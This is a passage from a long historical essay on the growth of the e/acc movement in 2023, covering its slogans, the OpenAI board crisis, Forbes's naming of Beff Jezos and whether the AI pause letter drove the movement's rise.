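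Humour helped spread e/acc's message and shielded it from criticism. Readers could not be sure whether a post was serious, a tone Verdon called "meta-ironic". He said people who care about their status don't want to be seen arguing with a cartoon frog or a cartoon of an "intergalactic Jeff Bezos". So e/acc grew while the people best placed to criticise it ignored it. He also said that e/acc was "literally trying to polarize the tech ecosystem". Once it was large enough, he wanted the two sides to hold serious debates and find the best compromise.

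The founders probably did not plan all of this. In the Space, bayeslord had called their vagueness unintentional. Verdon said on the podcast that they had "purposefully camouflaged" their message, but that was nine months later, when the movement was famous, and he may have been remembering a lucky accident as a strategy.

Vagueness made e/acc hard to criticise, whether or not anyone intended it. Verdon told Fridman that the movement talked about thermodynamics being its god. A critic who objects to this seems to have missed the joke, but if nobody objects, the idea keeps circulating and some people take it seriously. Supporters who joined through the memes also could not easily tell which parts the founders meant seriously.

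Masad wanted a catchy answer to the fear of AI killing everyone because, he said in the Space, the fear of runaway machines has old myths and famous films behind it. He had recently posted that his company's AI assistant, unable to fix a user's program, had asked for a screenshot, which nobody had programmed it to do. He found this charming, but a few magazines turned it into a story about a machine getting out of hand. The closest the movement came to a catchy answer was calling people who raised the fear "doomers".

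### The Kardashev scale and "Accelerate or die"

One of e/acc's favourite themes, climbing the Kardashev scale, sounds like a joke but is also a goal. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by how much power they use. In Verdon's version, a Type I civilisation produces as much power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, roughly 170,000 trillion watts. A Type II civilisation harnesses the whole output of the Sun, about two billion times as much, and Type III does the same for a galaxy. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. Reaching Type I would take nearly 9,000 times as much, or about 460 years of growth at 2% a year.

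Fridman read out four goals from a post titled "What the F* is e/acc". The first was to climb the Kardashev scale, using nuclear fission for now. The others were larger populations and economies, artificial general intelligence, and travel to other planets and stars. Verdon defended energy as a measure of progress because, unlike happiness, it "cannot be gamed". He said that someone who tried to maximise pleasure could end up scrolling TikTok forever. But energy use is very easy to game, since a country could raise its score by running electric heaters in an empty field.

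Compared with a galaxy, a planning dispute over a power station or a licence to train an AI model seems petty. But six months is a very small part of 460 years, so someone who really thought in Kardashev's terms might be patient about a pause if it reduced the chance of never getting there.

"Accelerate or die" has a similar double meaning. It follows the pattern of "Live Free or Die", the motto of New Hampshire, and it also sums up the founders' theory that living things must keep finding more energy or perish. The New Atlantis quotes Jezos saying that "degrowth is death". According to DT Next, the slogan hung on a large banner at a San Francisco party in November 2023. Joe Lonsdale used it in the title of his podcast episode *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, whose description calls e/acc a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements".

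Taken literally, the motto offers a false choice, as Techdirt complained, since countries whose economies barely grow for decades do not die. It is also odd for a movement opposed to predictions of doom, because e/acc's supporters were answering AI safety advocates' warning that going too fast might kill everyone with their own prediction that slowing down would.

### "Come and take it"

Another sign at the party showed a diagram of a neural network with the motto "Come and Take It". The phrase dates back at least to the Greek writer Plutarch, who reports that the Spartan king Leonidas gave this reply when the Persian king ordered the Spartans at Thermopylae to surrender their weapons.

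The Texan version is better known in America. In 1831 the Mexican authorities lent a small cannon to the settlers of Gonzales, Texas, for their defence. When relations worsened in 1835 and soldiers came to take it back, the settlers raised a flag with a picture of the cannon and the words "Come and take it". The skirmish that followed began the Texas Revolution. Supporters of gun rights later replaced the cannon with a modern rifle, making the flag a warning to any government that might confiscate guns. The flag at the party showed a neural network in place of the cannon.

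In the joke, the AI model is the citizen's weapon, the regulators are the Mexican army, and programmers are brave settlers. The joke suits software better than a cannon because a model is largely a file of numbers, and once thousands of people have copied the file, as they had with Meta's leaked model that March, there is no single object to seize. Technologists had also won an earlier fight with the US government, which, according to The New Atlantis, treated encryption code as a munition and restricted its export until programmers won the right to share it.

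The comparison with a weapon is awkward. Andreessen insisted that AI was a tool like any other, while regulators worried that powerful models could help people attack others. A picture of a neural network in place of a gun fits the regulators' concern. Many Americans would reply that citizens should have weapons too, but that is a different argument from saying that AI is harmless.

Hardly anyone was proposing to take models away either. A week before the party, President Biden had signed an executive order that would require developers of the very largest models to report to the government. On the podcast, Verdon complained that everybody would have to register their graphics chips and "their big matrices", which greatly overstated the requirement. Governments had not adopted Yudkowsky's plan, the best-known one that did involve force. The joke made a reporting requirement feel like an invasion,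 and supporters could enjoy it without knowing what the order required.

### Forks of the label

In programming, a fork is a copy of a program's code that someone develops in a new direction. Verdon called e/acc a "very thin cultural framework" from which people could make more opinionated forks. People usually named these forks by putting a different letter in front of "/acc", as accelerationists had done years earlier. By December 2023 Santiago Cortés had found at least seven. That September, a user called tekbog had posted, "are you Beff Jezos? name 10 e/acc forks", adapting an old online joke about music snobs who demand that a stranger in a band's T-shirt name three of its songs.

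Verdon saw forks as a defence. He told Fridman that he wanted "many, many variants", so that the movement would be "very hard to pinpoint and stop". Fridman's example of forking was Marxism, which had produced Soviet communism and Maoism. Verdon also cited forks to answer the charge that e/acc was a cult. He said that cults don't let members leave or start rival groups, whereas e/acc had no formal organisation and encouraged people to do both. That is a good answer to the charge, but it also means that nobody is responsible for what a supporter says, and that supporters can always answer criticism of one version by saying that another is the real one.

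Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer whom Santiago Cortés interviewed, doubted that so many labels were useful and thought people could simply have opinions. Santiago Cortés also quotes Ruby Justice Thelot, a teacher of design and media theory, who said the labels let people in technology feel they are doing something good and "have a common enemy".

The most serious offshoot of e/acc came in November 2023, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc, in which the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people, such as better vaccines and computer security, and to be much more careful about AI that might surpass humans. He shared some of the fears that had led to other people being called doomers. Verdon described d/acc without hostility as a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety.

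## The OpenAI crisis and national attention, November and December 2023

### The executive order and the party

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its strictest rules required any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations to tell the government about the training run, who held the finished model, and how it had performed in safety tests. OpenAI had never disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, but outside estimates put it at roughly a fifth of that threshold, so the rules probably covered no existing model. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, fast enough to reach 10^26 in under twelve days.

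Seven months earlier, the pause letter had asked for something similar, including official tracking of "large pools of computational capability". The government also adopted the Institute's measure, the amount of computation used in a training run. But it did not impose a pause, and companies that filed their reports could train any model they wanted. Signatories who had hoped to reach regulators could call this a partial success, though officials had by then also seen ChatGPT, the Senate hearing and the extinction statement.

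Biden's executive order soon mattered more to accelerationists than the pause letter, which companies could ignore. In early November, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, publicised an appeal to Biden that warned the order might restrict open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

The "Keep AI Open" party on Monday 6 November was also held in support of open-source AI. In a New York Times column reprinted by DT Next, Kevin Roose described several hundred people, mostly young men, in a three-storey nightclub in San Francisco. OpenAI had held an event for developers several blocks away a few hours earlier. Grimes was the DJ, and a start-up handed out fliers saying that "the messenger to the gods" was available. Roose called the evening "a coming-out bash of sorts" for e/acc.

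Verdon's company, Extropic, co-sponsored the party, according to Dodds in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*. Verdon helped produce it and, Baker-White reports, hailed it on Facebook as the start of a cyberpunk AI counterculture in the city. Grimes had not changed her mind since she warned the founders in March. She said she deeply disagreed with e/acc's ideas and had wanted to play in "enemy territory" to encourage discussion.

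Roose does not mention the pause letter in the version of his column that DT Next printed. In April people had argued over whether to stop training larger models, but at the party the issue was who would be allowed to have them. On that question, the partygoers were as opposed to OpenAI, which kept its best models to itself, as they were to the government.

### Altman's dismissal

Eleven days later, around noon in California on Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and many of the same people defended him. A non-profit controlled the company, so its directors could do this without asking Microsoft or the other investors. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples.

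Four directors decided to fire Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, had worked for Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had sat on the board of an effective altruist charity. Because the board gave no explanation, people on X who knew about Toner's and McCauley's ties to effective altruism could attribute the firing to those ties.

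Accelerationists took less than a day to blame "doomers" for Sam Altman's dismissal. Dodds quotes a young AI entrepreneur, Christian Lewis, who wrote eight hours after the dismissal, "This is the doomer terrorist opening salvo." Andreessen posted "E/Acc!" A fan account for Elon Musk said that the doomers had won, while Verdon, still posting as Jezos, predicted that nobody would trust doomers again.

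The next few days seemed to prove them right. On 19 November the board made Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, interim chief executive. Shear had written on X that September that he wanted AI to slow down rather than pause. If its current speed was ten and a pause was zero, he preferred one or two. Nothing else in the crisis came as close to the pause letter's demand.

Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered Altman a job. Sutskever signed their letter and apologised for his part in the dismissal. By 22 November Altman had his job back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had lost their seats on the board.

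Altman was an odd hero for accelerationists. In May he had recommended licences for powerful models and signed the extinction statement, which made him a good example of what Andreessen called a bootlegger. Truthdig described him as having one foot in the AI safety camp. In November, accelerationists backed him more because of his opponents' reputation than because of his own opinions.

Truthdig says that the press framed the crisis as effective altruists against accelerationists, and that Altman's return gave accelerationism a "burst of momentum". Some effective altruists feared that the affair would hurt their reputation as badly as the collapse of FTX had. The blame fell on their movement as a whole, and the posts that Dodds quotes don't mention the Future of Life Institute or its letter.

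### What the directors were worried about

Evidence against the story of a doomer coup began to appear on 18 November, when OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal came from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. When Shear took the job, he wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning and found that the dismissal was not over any specific disagreement about safety. He added that he would not have accepted without the board's support for selling OpenAI's products.

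A few months later a person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part in Altman's dismissal. The board's main worry, the person said, was that Altman was gathering power within the company and making himself hard to supervise. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, ruled out concern about the pace of development as a cause, and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish a full report, and with Altman back in charge it had reason to prefer an uncontroversial explanation.

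The fullest accounts came in May 2026, when former directors and executives testified in a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said he had later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed.

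Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who briefly replaced Altman, gave similar evidence. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she complained Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been considering his concerns for about a year before the dismissal. If his memory is right, his concerns began around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, several months before the pause letter.

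Altman denied the accusations. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he attributed some of the trouble to misunderstandings. The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May because Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide whether Altman had been honest. The witnesses against him were not neutral, since Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats and Sutskever and Murati had started rival AI companies. Still, their accounts fit together and match what Dodds's source said more than two years before the trial.

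Safety was among the board's concerns. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley said the directors had "buckets of concerns" and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Among other things, she worried that the non-profit might be losing control of the business just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. They asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance, to assume this was true. He said no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

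People on X were therefore right that some of the directors cared about AI safety and had links to effective altruism, but they were wrong to infer that the board had dismissed Altman to slow AI down. Even a director who wanted OpenAI to move as fast as possible would need a chief executive who told the truth about which checks the company had done. The posts took eight hours to appear, but Toner did not publicly explain the board's reasons in detail until May 2024, so most people had made up their minds about the crisis long before they could check their view.

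### Forbes names Beff Jezos

On Friday 1 December, nine days after Altman's return, Forbes reporter Emily Baker-White revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon. She had matched details Jezos gave about himself with public facts about Verdon. Catalin Grigoras, director of the National Center for Media Forensics, then compared recordings of Jezos with talks Verdon had given under his own name. Baker-White reported his finding that the speaker in one recording was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than any other person.

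Figures like this are normally likelihood ratios, and her wording overstates what a likelihood ratio shows. The ratio measures how much more probable the similarity between two voices would be if one person had made both recordings than if two people had. The odds that Jezos was Verdon are this ratio multiplied by the odds before the voice test. If Jezos could have been any of 8 billion people, the odds after the test would still be about 2,700 to 1 against Verdon. But Jezos had said that he had studied physics and wanted to build hardware for AI. If details like these narrowed the field to a thousand people, the odds would be almost 3,000 to 1 in Verdon's favour. Most of the work of identifying him was ordinary reporting, and Verdon settled the question by confirming that he ran the account.

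Forbes said it was naming him because it believed this was "in the public interest as Jezos's influence grows". As evidence of that influence, Baker-White cited his 50,000 followers, Andreessen's praise, Tan's habit of calling him "brother" and Musk's approval of his memes. She also quoted some of his harsher posts, including one that called doomers "instrumental to forces of evil and civilizational decline".

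In the interview Verdon was milder. Studio Dirt quoted his remark that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the intensity of the account was "what gets algorithmically amplified". But he was no less ambitious, telling Baker-White that e/acc was "trying to solve culture by engineering". He expected computers to solve legal problems eventually because he saw law as code written in ordinary language. Fred Turner, a Stanford professor who has studied accelerationism, replied that the world doesn't work like that, and that anyone who persuades people it does will gain much of the power that governments normally hold.

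Many people in technology thought Forbes had wronged Verdon. The most detailed complaint came the next day in *Thot Police*, by Mike Solana, who runs the newsletter Pirate Wires and worked at Peter Thiel's investment firm. Solana called the article a "dox", the publication of someone's identity against their will. He argued that Verdon, with a young company and a modest following, had too little power to justify it, and that e/acc was "not even a movement" but a funny meme. He thought Forbes was really aiming at Andreessen and Tan, and warning other anonymous posters not to side with them.

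Solana also defended anonymity in general. He wrote that Americans had published political arguments under false names since the country's founding, and that over the previous eight years people with unpopular opinions on public health, crime or gender had needed the same protection. He accused Baker-White of using the fact that e/acc borrows from Nick Land, who has embraced racist ideas, to hint that Verdon was a white nationalist. He also criticised Verdon for talking to Forbes, since without the interview there would have been little to publish.

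Solana's complaint about the suggestion of racism is fair, since he says nothing Verdon ever posted supports it, but Nick Land belonged in the article because e/acc's founders credit him. Solana is less convincing about influence, because the prominent technology investor Marc Andreessen had listed the account among his patron saints, and within a day Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attacked the movement by name.

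Verdon's role at Extropic is a better reason for disclosing his identity than his influence is, because he stood to gain from the loose rules on computing power that he argued for as Jezos. He had said he wanted to build AI hardware, but his readers did not know his name or the company's. Forbes could have reported that Jezos ran such a company without naming him, but the field is small and somebody would soon have worked it out. Still, supporters of anonymous debate can fairly argue that readers should have judged his arguments without knowing who wrote them.

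The Forbes article does not appear to have damaged Verdon's standing. The day after it appeared, he posted a photograph of himself under his real name, which The New Atlantis reproduces. Within days Extropic announced it had raised about $14 million. On 8 December he and bayeslord told their side on the Upstream podcast episode *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), with Nathan Labenz, who had argued with them about AI safety in March. Verdon's following grew, and Roose thought that e/acc had lost some of its mystique but that its supporters were as enthusiastic as before.

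Both sides in this quarrel explained e/acc through effective altruism. Baker-White called e/acc a reaction to it, and Solana described effective altruism as the "philosophical agent" of OpenAI's "near death experience", though Shear had already denied that safety was the cause. Solana does not mention the pause letter. For an accelerationist writing in December, the OpenAI crisis was a more recent and more frightening grievance, because the Institute had only asked for a pause, while OpenAI's directors had removed its chief executive.

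### Raimondo's warning

On 2 December Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in Simi Valley, California, in what the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Raimondo to Participate in Reagan National Defense Forum* (2023) had announced as a fireside chat. She spoke mainly about chips, and Martin (2023), in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, reported that she called for more money to enforce the export controls that kept the most advanced ones out of China.

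Raimondo's comment on e/acc was brief. She described a Silicon Valley view as "move fast and break things" and "effective acceleration", and said, "We can't embrace that with AI, it's too dangerous." The first phrase is Facebook's old motto, which Baker-White had compared to e/acc in an article the day before. Raimondo or her staff may have read the article, but plenty of people had made the comparison. She also got the movement's name slightly wrong, so she may not have known much about it.

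However little she knew, her opinion mattered because Biden's order had told her department to collect reports on the largest models, and the department already decided which chips American companies could sell abroad. In March, bayeslord had called chips the industry's most fragile point, and now the official who controlled their export had told an audience that his movement was dangerous. But she did not want a pause. She wanted the United States to keep its lead of "a couple years" over China, whereas the Future of Life Institute had argued that China was far enough behind for America to stop for six months.

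Dylan Dean, a software engineer, attacked this combination in the National Interest article *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*. He argued that Raimondo should leave companies alone either way, because America must stay ahead of China if AI is too dangerous, and nobody should slow AI down if it isn't. His argument works if the danger is that China will use AI against America. But a powerful American system could also escape its makers' control, and against that danger a lead over China would be useful mainly because it left time for caution.

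### Into the newspapers

On 10 December The New York Times published Roose's column on e/acc. Roose had first heard of the movement about a year earlier and dismissed it as a fringe novelty, "a bunch of Twitter-addicted techies with persecution complexes". He changed his mind when Andreessen and other prominent people began appearing in its Spaces. DT Next's reprint calls e/acc a "cheeky response" to effective altruism and describes their quarrel as one of several near-religious splits in San Francisco. Peter Park, who ran an AI safety advocacy group, told Roose that e/acc was "a dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with AI". Verdon declined an interview because he felt he had received enough attention that week.

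Roose thought supporters of e/acc took the warnings from Washington as proof that "they had trolled the right people". Raimondo's remark could not have frightened people who had mocked officials for eighteen months, and it showed everyone else that the movement was important enough for a Cabinet secretary to mention. On 19 December The Free Press reported that Spaces which once drew fewer than ten people now drew up to 10,000. By then reporters had several ways to explain e/acc to general readers, including effective altruism, Altman's dismissal and the man behind the cartoon. In Truthdig, Torres mentioned a "pause" only in passing, as something that some people worried about AI wanted.

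On 29 December, the Lex Fridman Podcast released a long interview in which Verdon spoke under his own name about the account he had run in secret. TFTC's *Beff Jezos, E/acc Movement, Physics, Computation & AGI* (2024) quotes him as saying "restricting your speech back propagates to restricting your thoughts". Backpropagation trains a neural network by working backwards from errors in its output to correct whatever produced them. Verdon meant that people who are kept from saying something in public eventually stop thinking it in private. He considered pseudonyms essential to an efficient marketplace of ideas.

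He complained about regulation, citing Biden's order, and defended billionaires. *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him calling great wealth "proof-of-stake voting", after the cryptocurrency systems that give more say to people who hold more coins. He thought customers had made Bezos rich by choosing Amazon and so had entrusted him with large projects, whereas politicians win elections by speaking well on television. But Amazon's customers are paying for goods, and few of them mean to express an opinion on space colonies. His other example of a billionaire who could plan for centuries was Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter nine months before.

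## How much of the growth the letter explains

When Masad spoke to the founders in early March 2023, he called e/acc "still kind of a nerdy thing". Nine months later, a Cabinet secretary warned a defence conference against it. The pause letter came out near the start of that period, which makes it an obvious possible cause of the growth. Showing that it drove the growth would require comparing how fast e/acc was growing before news of the letter broke on 28 March with how fast it grew in the months that followed. Nobody seems to have published either figure.

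### The published numbers

Only a handful of the published numbers about e/acc's size have even a rough date.

| Date | Measure | Number | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2022 | Listeners in the founders' late-night Spaces | 5 to 20 | bayeslord, in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* |
| June and October 2022 | Likes on three tweets about e/acc, some months later | about 170 to just over 200 | Know Your Meme |
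| About 30 November 2023 | Followers of Beff Jezos | 50,000 | Verdon, on the Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Early December 2023 | Followers of Beff Jezos | 67,100 | Santiago Cortés |
| December 2023 | Listeners in the largest e/acc Spaces | up to 10,000 | The Free Press |

None of these numbers measures the movement in the weeks just before and after the letter. Comparing the earliest with the latest wouldn't isolate the letter's effect, because different growth histories can produce the same totals. For example, an account might have had 12,000 followers at the end of March 2023 and about 52,000 at the end of November. If it had already been growing by a fifth every month, it would have reached that total without the letter. If it had been growing by a tenth a month, it would have reached only about 26,000, so something else must have doubled its audience. Without Jezos's follower counts for March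 2023 and the months before it, either history could be his. The Internet Archive keeps old copies of some Twitter profile pages, and a few from that spring would be more useful than anything published so far.

Counts of profiles carrying the "e/acc" tag would be better still. Tucker and Jones (2023), of Stony Brook University, studied the profile texts of American Twitter users from early 2015 to 30 June 2022 and found that listing one's pronouns had become much more common. Their method would suit e/acc, which one Twitter user, quoted by Santiago Cortés, called "pronouns for tech people". But their data stop a month after the founders announced the movement, and Twitter began charging researchers for access to its data in the spring of 2023, when such a count would have been most interesting.

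Google Trends tracks searches for a term over time, so it could help show when e/acc grew. But it scales each term to its own busiest period, and someone who saw an argument on Twitter and added a tag might never have searched for the word. No one writing about e/acc seems to have used Google Trends to compare the weeks before the letter with the weeks after.

No one seems to have counted the posts about the letter either. Struckman and Kupiec call the public reaction "explosive" and write that people made just about every possible argument for and against the letter within weeks, but they studied signatories and give no figures for posts. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, cites the closest thing to a measured reaction, a survey of 2,407 Americans in which 59% supported "the Pause letters". The paper also uses that phrase for the extinction statement, which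 did not ask for a pause, so the 59% may refer to support for that statement. In any case, a poll of the public can't show how many technologists joined a movement against the letter.

### Fifty thousand followers, then sixty-seven

Only the two follower counts are directly comparable. Verdon told Fridman that he had "just reached 50K followers" when Forbes contacted him. Baker-White's article of 1 December and Solana in Pirate Wires give the same number.

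The count of 67,100 comes from an undated newsletter, probably from the week of 4 December, because it links to news of layoffs that Spotify and the Canadian broadcaster CBC announced that day. Between the two counts Verdon gained about 17,100 followers, a rise of 34%. His first 50,000 came at an average of about 640 a week after the founding tweet, so this gain was more than 25 times his weekly average. His growth must have been uneven, though, and he may already have been gaining followers quickly during the OpenAI crisis.

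The rounding probably makes little difference. If "50,000" stands for anything between 49,500 and 50,500, the rise was between 33% and 36%. Rounding to the nearest 10,000 would widen the range to between 22% and 49%, but Verdon's "just reached" makes such coarse rounding unlikely. Santiago Cortés gets Verdon's handle slightly wrong but clearly means the same account.

A bigger problem is that follower counts don't reliably measure support. Some people follow an account because they agree with it, others because its owner is in the news or because they want to argue with him. One account is also a poor stand-in for a movement with no membership list, especially as most of its supporters posted to much smaller audiences. The comparison suggests that the Forbes article won Verdon a lot of attention, but even that isn't certain, because Raimondo attacked e/acc the next day and Extropic announced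 its funding within days. The comparison also starts eight months after the letter, so it isn't evidence of what happened in April.

### When people noticed the label

By 22 March 2023, the date on the letter, e/acc already had its name, manifesto and insults. Andreessen had praised it, and Grimes had told its founders they were frightening people. The letter could still have spread the label beyond this small, well-connected circle.

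The earliest clue about when that happened is Know Your Meme's entry on e/acc. It was probably written in mid-April 2023, two or three weeks after the news of the letter, because it gives the likes that a tweet of 19 June 2022 had collected in ten months and those that two tweets of 16 and 17 October had collected in six. The timing fits the idea that the letter had drawn attention to e/acc. But every tweet that the entry dates is from 2022, and the editors describe the movement's virality as "moderate" and don't mention the letter. If the letter had set off a wave of popular e/acc posts, they would have had newer and larger examples to choose from. This is only a hint, because such entries concentrate on how a thing began.

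Other observers put the spread later. According to Santiago Cortés, writing in December, the machine-learning engineer Daniel Bashir had noticed the label on more and more profiles "a few months ago". He said that a fairly small subculture had acquired "a very loud voice". In December, "a few months ago" more naturally means some time between August and October than late March. That agrees with the dated sightings, since the press had noticed "e/acc" in Andreessen's profile by 28 July and in Tan's by 7 September.

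Some people came across the movement later still. In Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), published on 20 December, a writer who had followed accelerationism for years attributed the subject's return to a recent "flurry of activity amongst the e/acc set". Linguists joked about the name at the end of the month in Language Log's *Effective X* (2023). On 5 January, Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024) still called e/acc an "obscure theory" and said readers would soon hear more about it.

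These are impressions, and people usually notice a fashion some time after it starts. The dispute over the letter in the spring could also have won over a few influential people whom others copied in the autumn. But if opposition to the letter had been the main cause of the growth, someone should have remarked on a rush of new supporters in April, and no one seems to have done so.

### What founders and supporters credit

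Before the letter existed, the founders attributed their success to having named beliefs that many people already held. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December, Verdon still traced the movement to the pessimism of late 2021 and early 2022.

Verdon did bring up a more recent scare. "We almost lost OpenAI to this ideology," he said, referring to people who wanted to slow AI down. For a written case for caution, Fridman chose a new paper by Bengio, Hinton and others. Among other things, it recommended that governments and companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Verdon thought the proportion was arbitrary. He agreed that companies should be liable for what their systems do, and expected private auditors to appear because customers would want them. Both men seem to have found the events and documents of the autumn more useful than the March letter.

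Verdon had a reason to tell the story this way. He wanted people to see e/acc as an optimistic movement with its own philosophy, and admitting that his opponents had brought in its members would have weakened that image. He may also not know why people joined.

Supporters have said little about their reasons. The organiser Rohan Pandey spoke of the thermodynamic will of the universe. The accelerationist who argued with readers of LessWrong mentioned money that Sam Bankman-Fried had stolen from him. Andreessen said panic in Washington prompted his June essay. That explanation comes closer to the letter, but it fits the Senate hearing in May at least as well. Santiago Cortés thought many ordinary users with the tag hoped to be grouped with people like Andreessen and Tan, though she was guessing and disliked the movement. No prominent supporter seems to have said that they joined because of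 the letter. Nobody has surveyed the others, so a few hundred converts from that week could easily have gone unrecorded.

### Other causes

Of the other explanations for e/acc's growth, ChatGPT is the hardest to separate from the letter, because it helped to cause the letter. OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022. In The New Atlantis, the writer Nadia Asparouhova credits its "explosive success" with showing the public what AI might do, and with turning AI safety from a niche subculture into an unlikely public face of the argument. People who became excited about AI that winter could have joined e/acc while those who became frightened signed the letter, so the two camps could have grown side by side without either doing much for the other. GPT-4 causes the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because it was released in the same month as the letter and even monthly figures could not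 separate their effects.

Accelerationists had Meta's leaked LLaMA model to defend before anybody proposed a pause. In the Space of 3 March, Masad called the leak "amazing" and said that the world needed "more unrestricted accelerationism". People still wanted models to be open to everyone after the argument about the letter had ended, and this drew several hundred of them to the nightclub party in November.

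The collapse of FTX damaged effective altruism, the movement that e/acc's founders had named themselves against. But FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and e/acc was still niche four months later, so the scandal can't have caused much of e/acc's growth on its own.

Verdon gave some credit to Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022, telling Fridman that people had freedom of speech there thanks to the purchase. Pew Research Center found, in data that run to April 2023, that the most active fifth of Twitter's users posted about 25% less per month after Musk took over, which may have left more room for newcomers. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to expect to be using the site a year later (45% to 36%), which might have helped a movement hostile to regulation. However, an informal Twitter poll of effective accelerationists, which Asparouhova mentions, split roughly evenly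 between left and right.

On 28 March, the day the letter became public, Fortune (2023) covered reports that Twitter was boosting the posts of certain well-known users, apparently including Andreessen. If the reports were right, Andreessen's reposts reached more people than those of an ordinary user with as many followers. Still, Musk's changes affected everyone on Twitter, so they may explain why loud groups did well there in 2023, but not why e/acc did better than the others.

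The investors' endorsements fit the dates best. Andreessen published his first essay on 6 June, the tag was in his profile by late July, and Bashir's "few months ago" falls soon afterwards. The endorsements could plausibly have driven growth, because young founders have good reason to copy people who might fund them. The growth probably also attracted investors, who like to attach themselves to things that are already spreading. By October, according to 404 Media, Andreessen was formalising a position that had already gained traction.

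The extinction statement came a week before Andreessen's first essay. Anyone who joined e/acc in June because powerful people seemed to want AI stopped could have been reacting to the statement, the letter, the Senate hearing or all three.

The movement got by far the most publicity in the last six weeks of the year. Lichtenberg writes that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Andreessen reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, who runs a fabrication company in Michigan. Parlmer told "doomer people" that they had "shot your shot" and that everybody was now ready to throw them out of polite company. An account named "Beff Jezos — e/acc" replied that this had always been their plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert." The thread could give followers of Andreessen who had never heard of the movement a dramatic event, a villain and the e/acc label all at once. The letter had also started a dispute, but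 in March Andreessen had not yet publicly adopted the label.

### The case for the letter

Before the letter, e/acc's opponents were hard for an outsider to identify. In early March the founders were arguing against a 2019 philosophy paper, a web forum and people they met at parties. When somebody in the Space asked what policies the decels wanted, bayeslord could only list things he had heard people suggest. After 28 March anyone could read the Institute's demand in a few minutes.

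The well-known signatories made the letter's demand harder to ignore. Besides Musk and Wozniak, the early signatories included Andrew Yang, the 2020 presidential candidate, and Rachel Bronson, who led the group behind the Doomsday Clock. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* calls the letter a "milestone in the march of existential AI dread toward mainstream awareness". Programmers who had never heard of Yudkowsky now had familiar people, such as Wozniak, to disagree with.

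The letter also raised a yes-or-no question. People who answered no might look for others who agreed, and e/acc already had a name, a stock of jokes and a tag that was quick to add. Twitter's ranking software favoured posts that started arguments, so it would have shown posts about the letter to many people. None of the other events considered as explanations did all of this before the summer.

The letter may also have contributed to the growth indirectly, which would explain the delay. Perhaps it recruited few people itself but helped make the danger of AI a subject for politicians, whose interest alarmed Andreessen, and his essays and profile then brought in the founders who watched him. One part of this account is documented, since Andreessen's complaint about people who want "a ban on AI development" links to a news report about the letter.

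Most of these links would probably have held without the letter. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and Hinton's departure from Google, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement all came within nine weeks of the letter. People who opposed the pause could also agree with Ng, LeCun or LAION without ever encountering Beff Jezos. The letter certainly created a large opposition, but there is no evidence that much of it joined e/acc.

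### Asparouhova's explanation

Asparouhova doubts that disputes over AI safety explain e/acc's wider appeal, though she gives the letter a prominent place in her essay. In earlier technological booms, she writes, engineers generally promoted their inventions while the public caught up, and she thinks e/acc's supporters were reacting to the unusual sight of technologists worrying about their own work. But she points out that many people who joined the movement were not involved with AI, so a quarrel about how to train it can hardly have attracted them.

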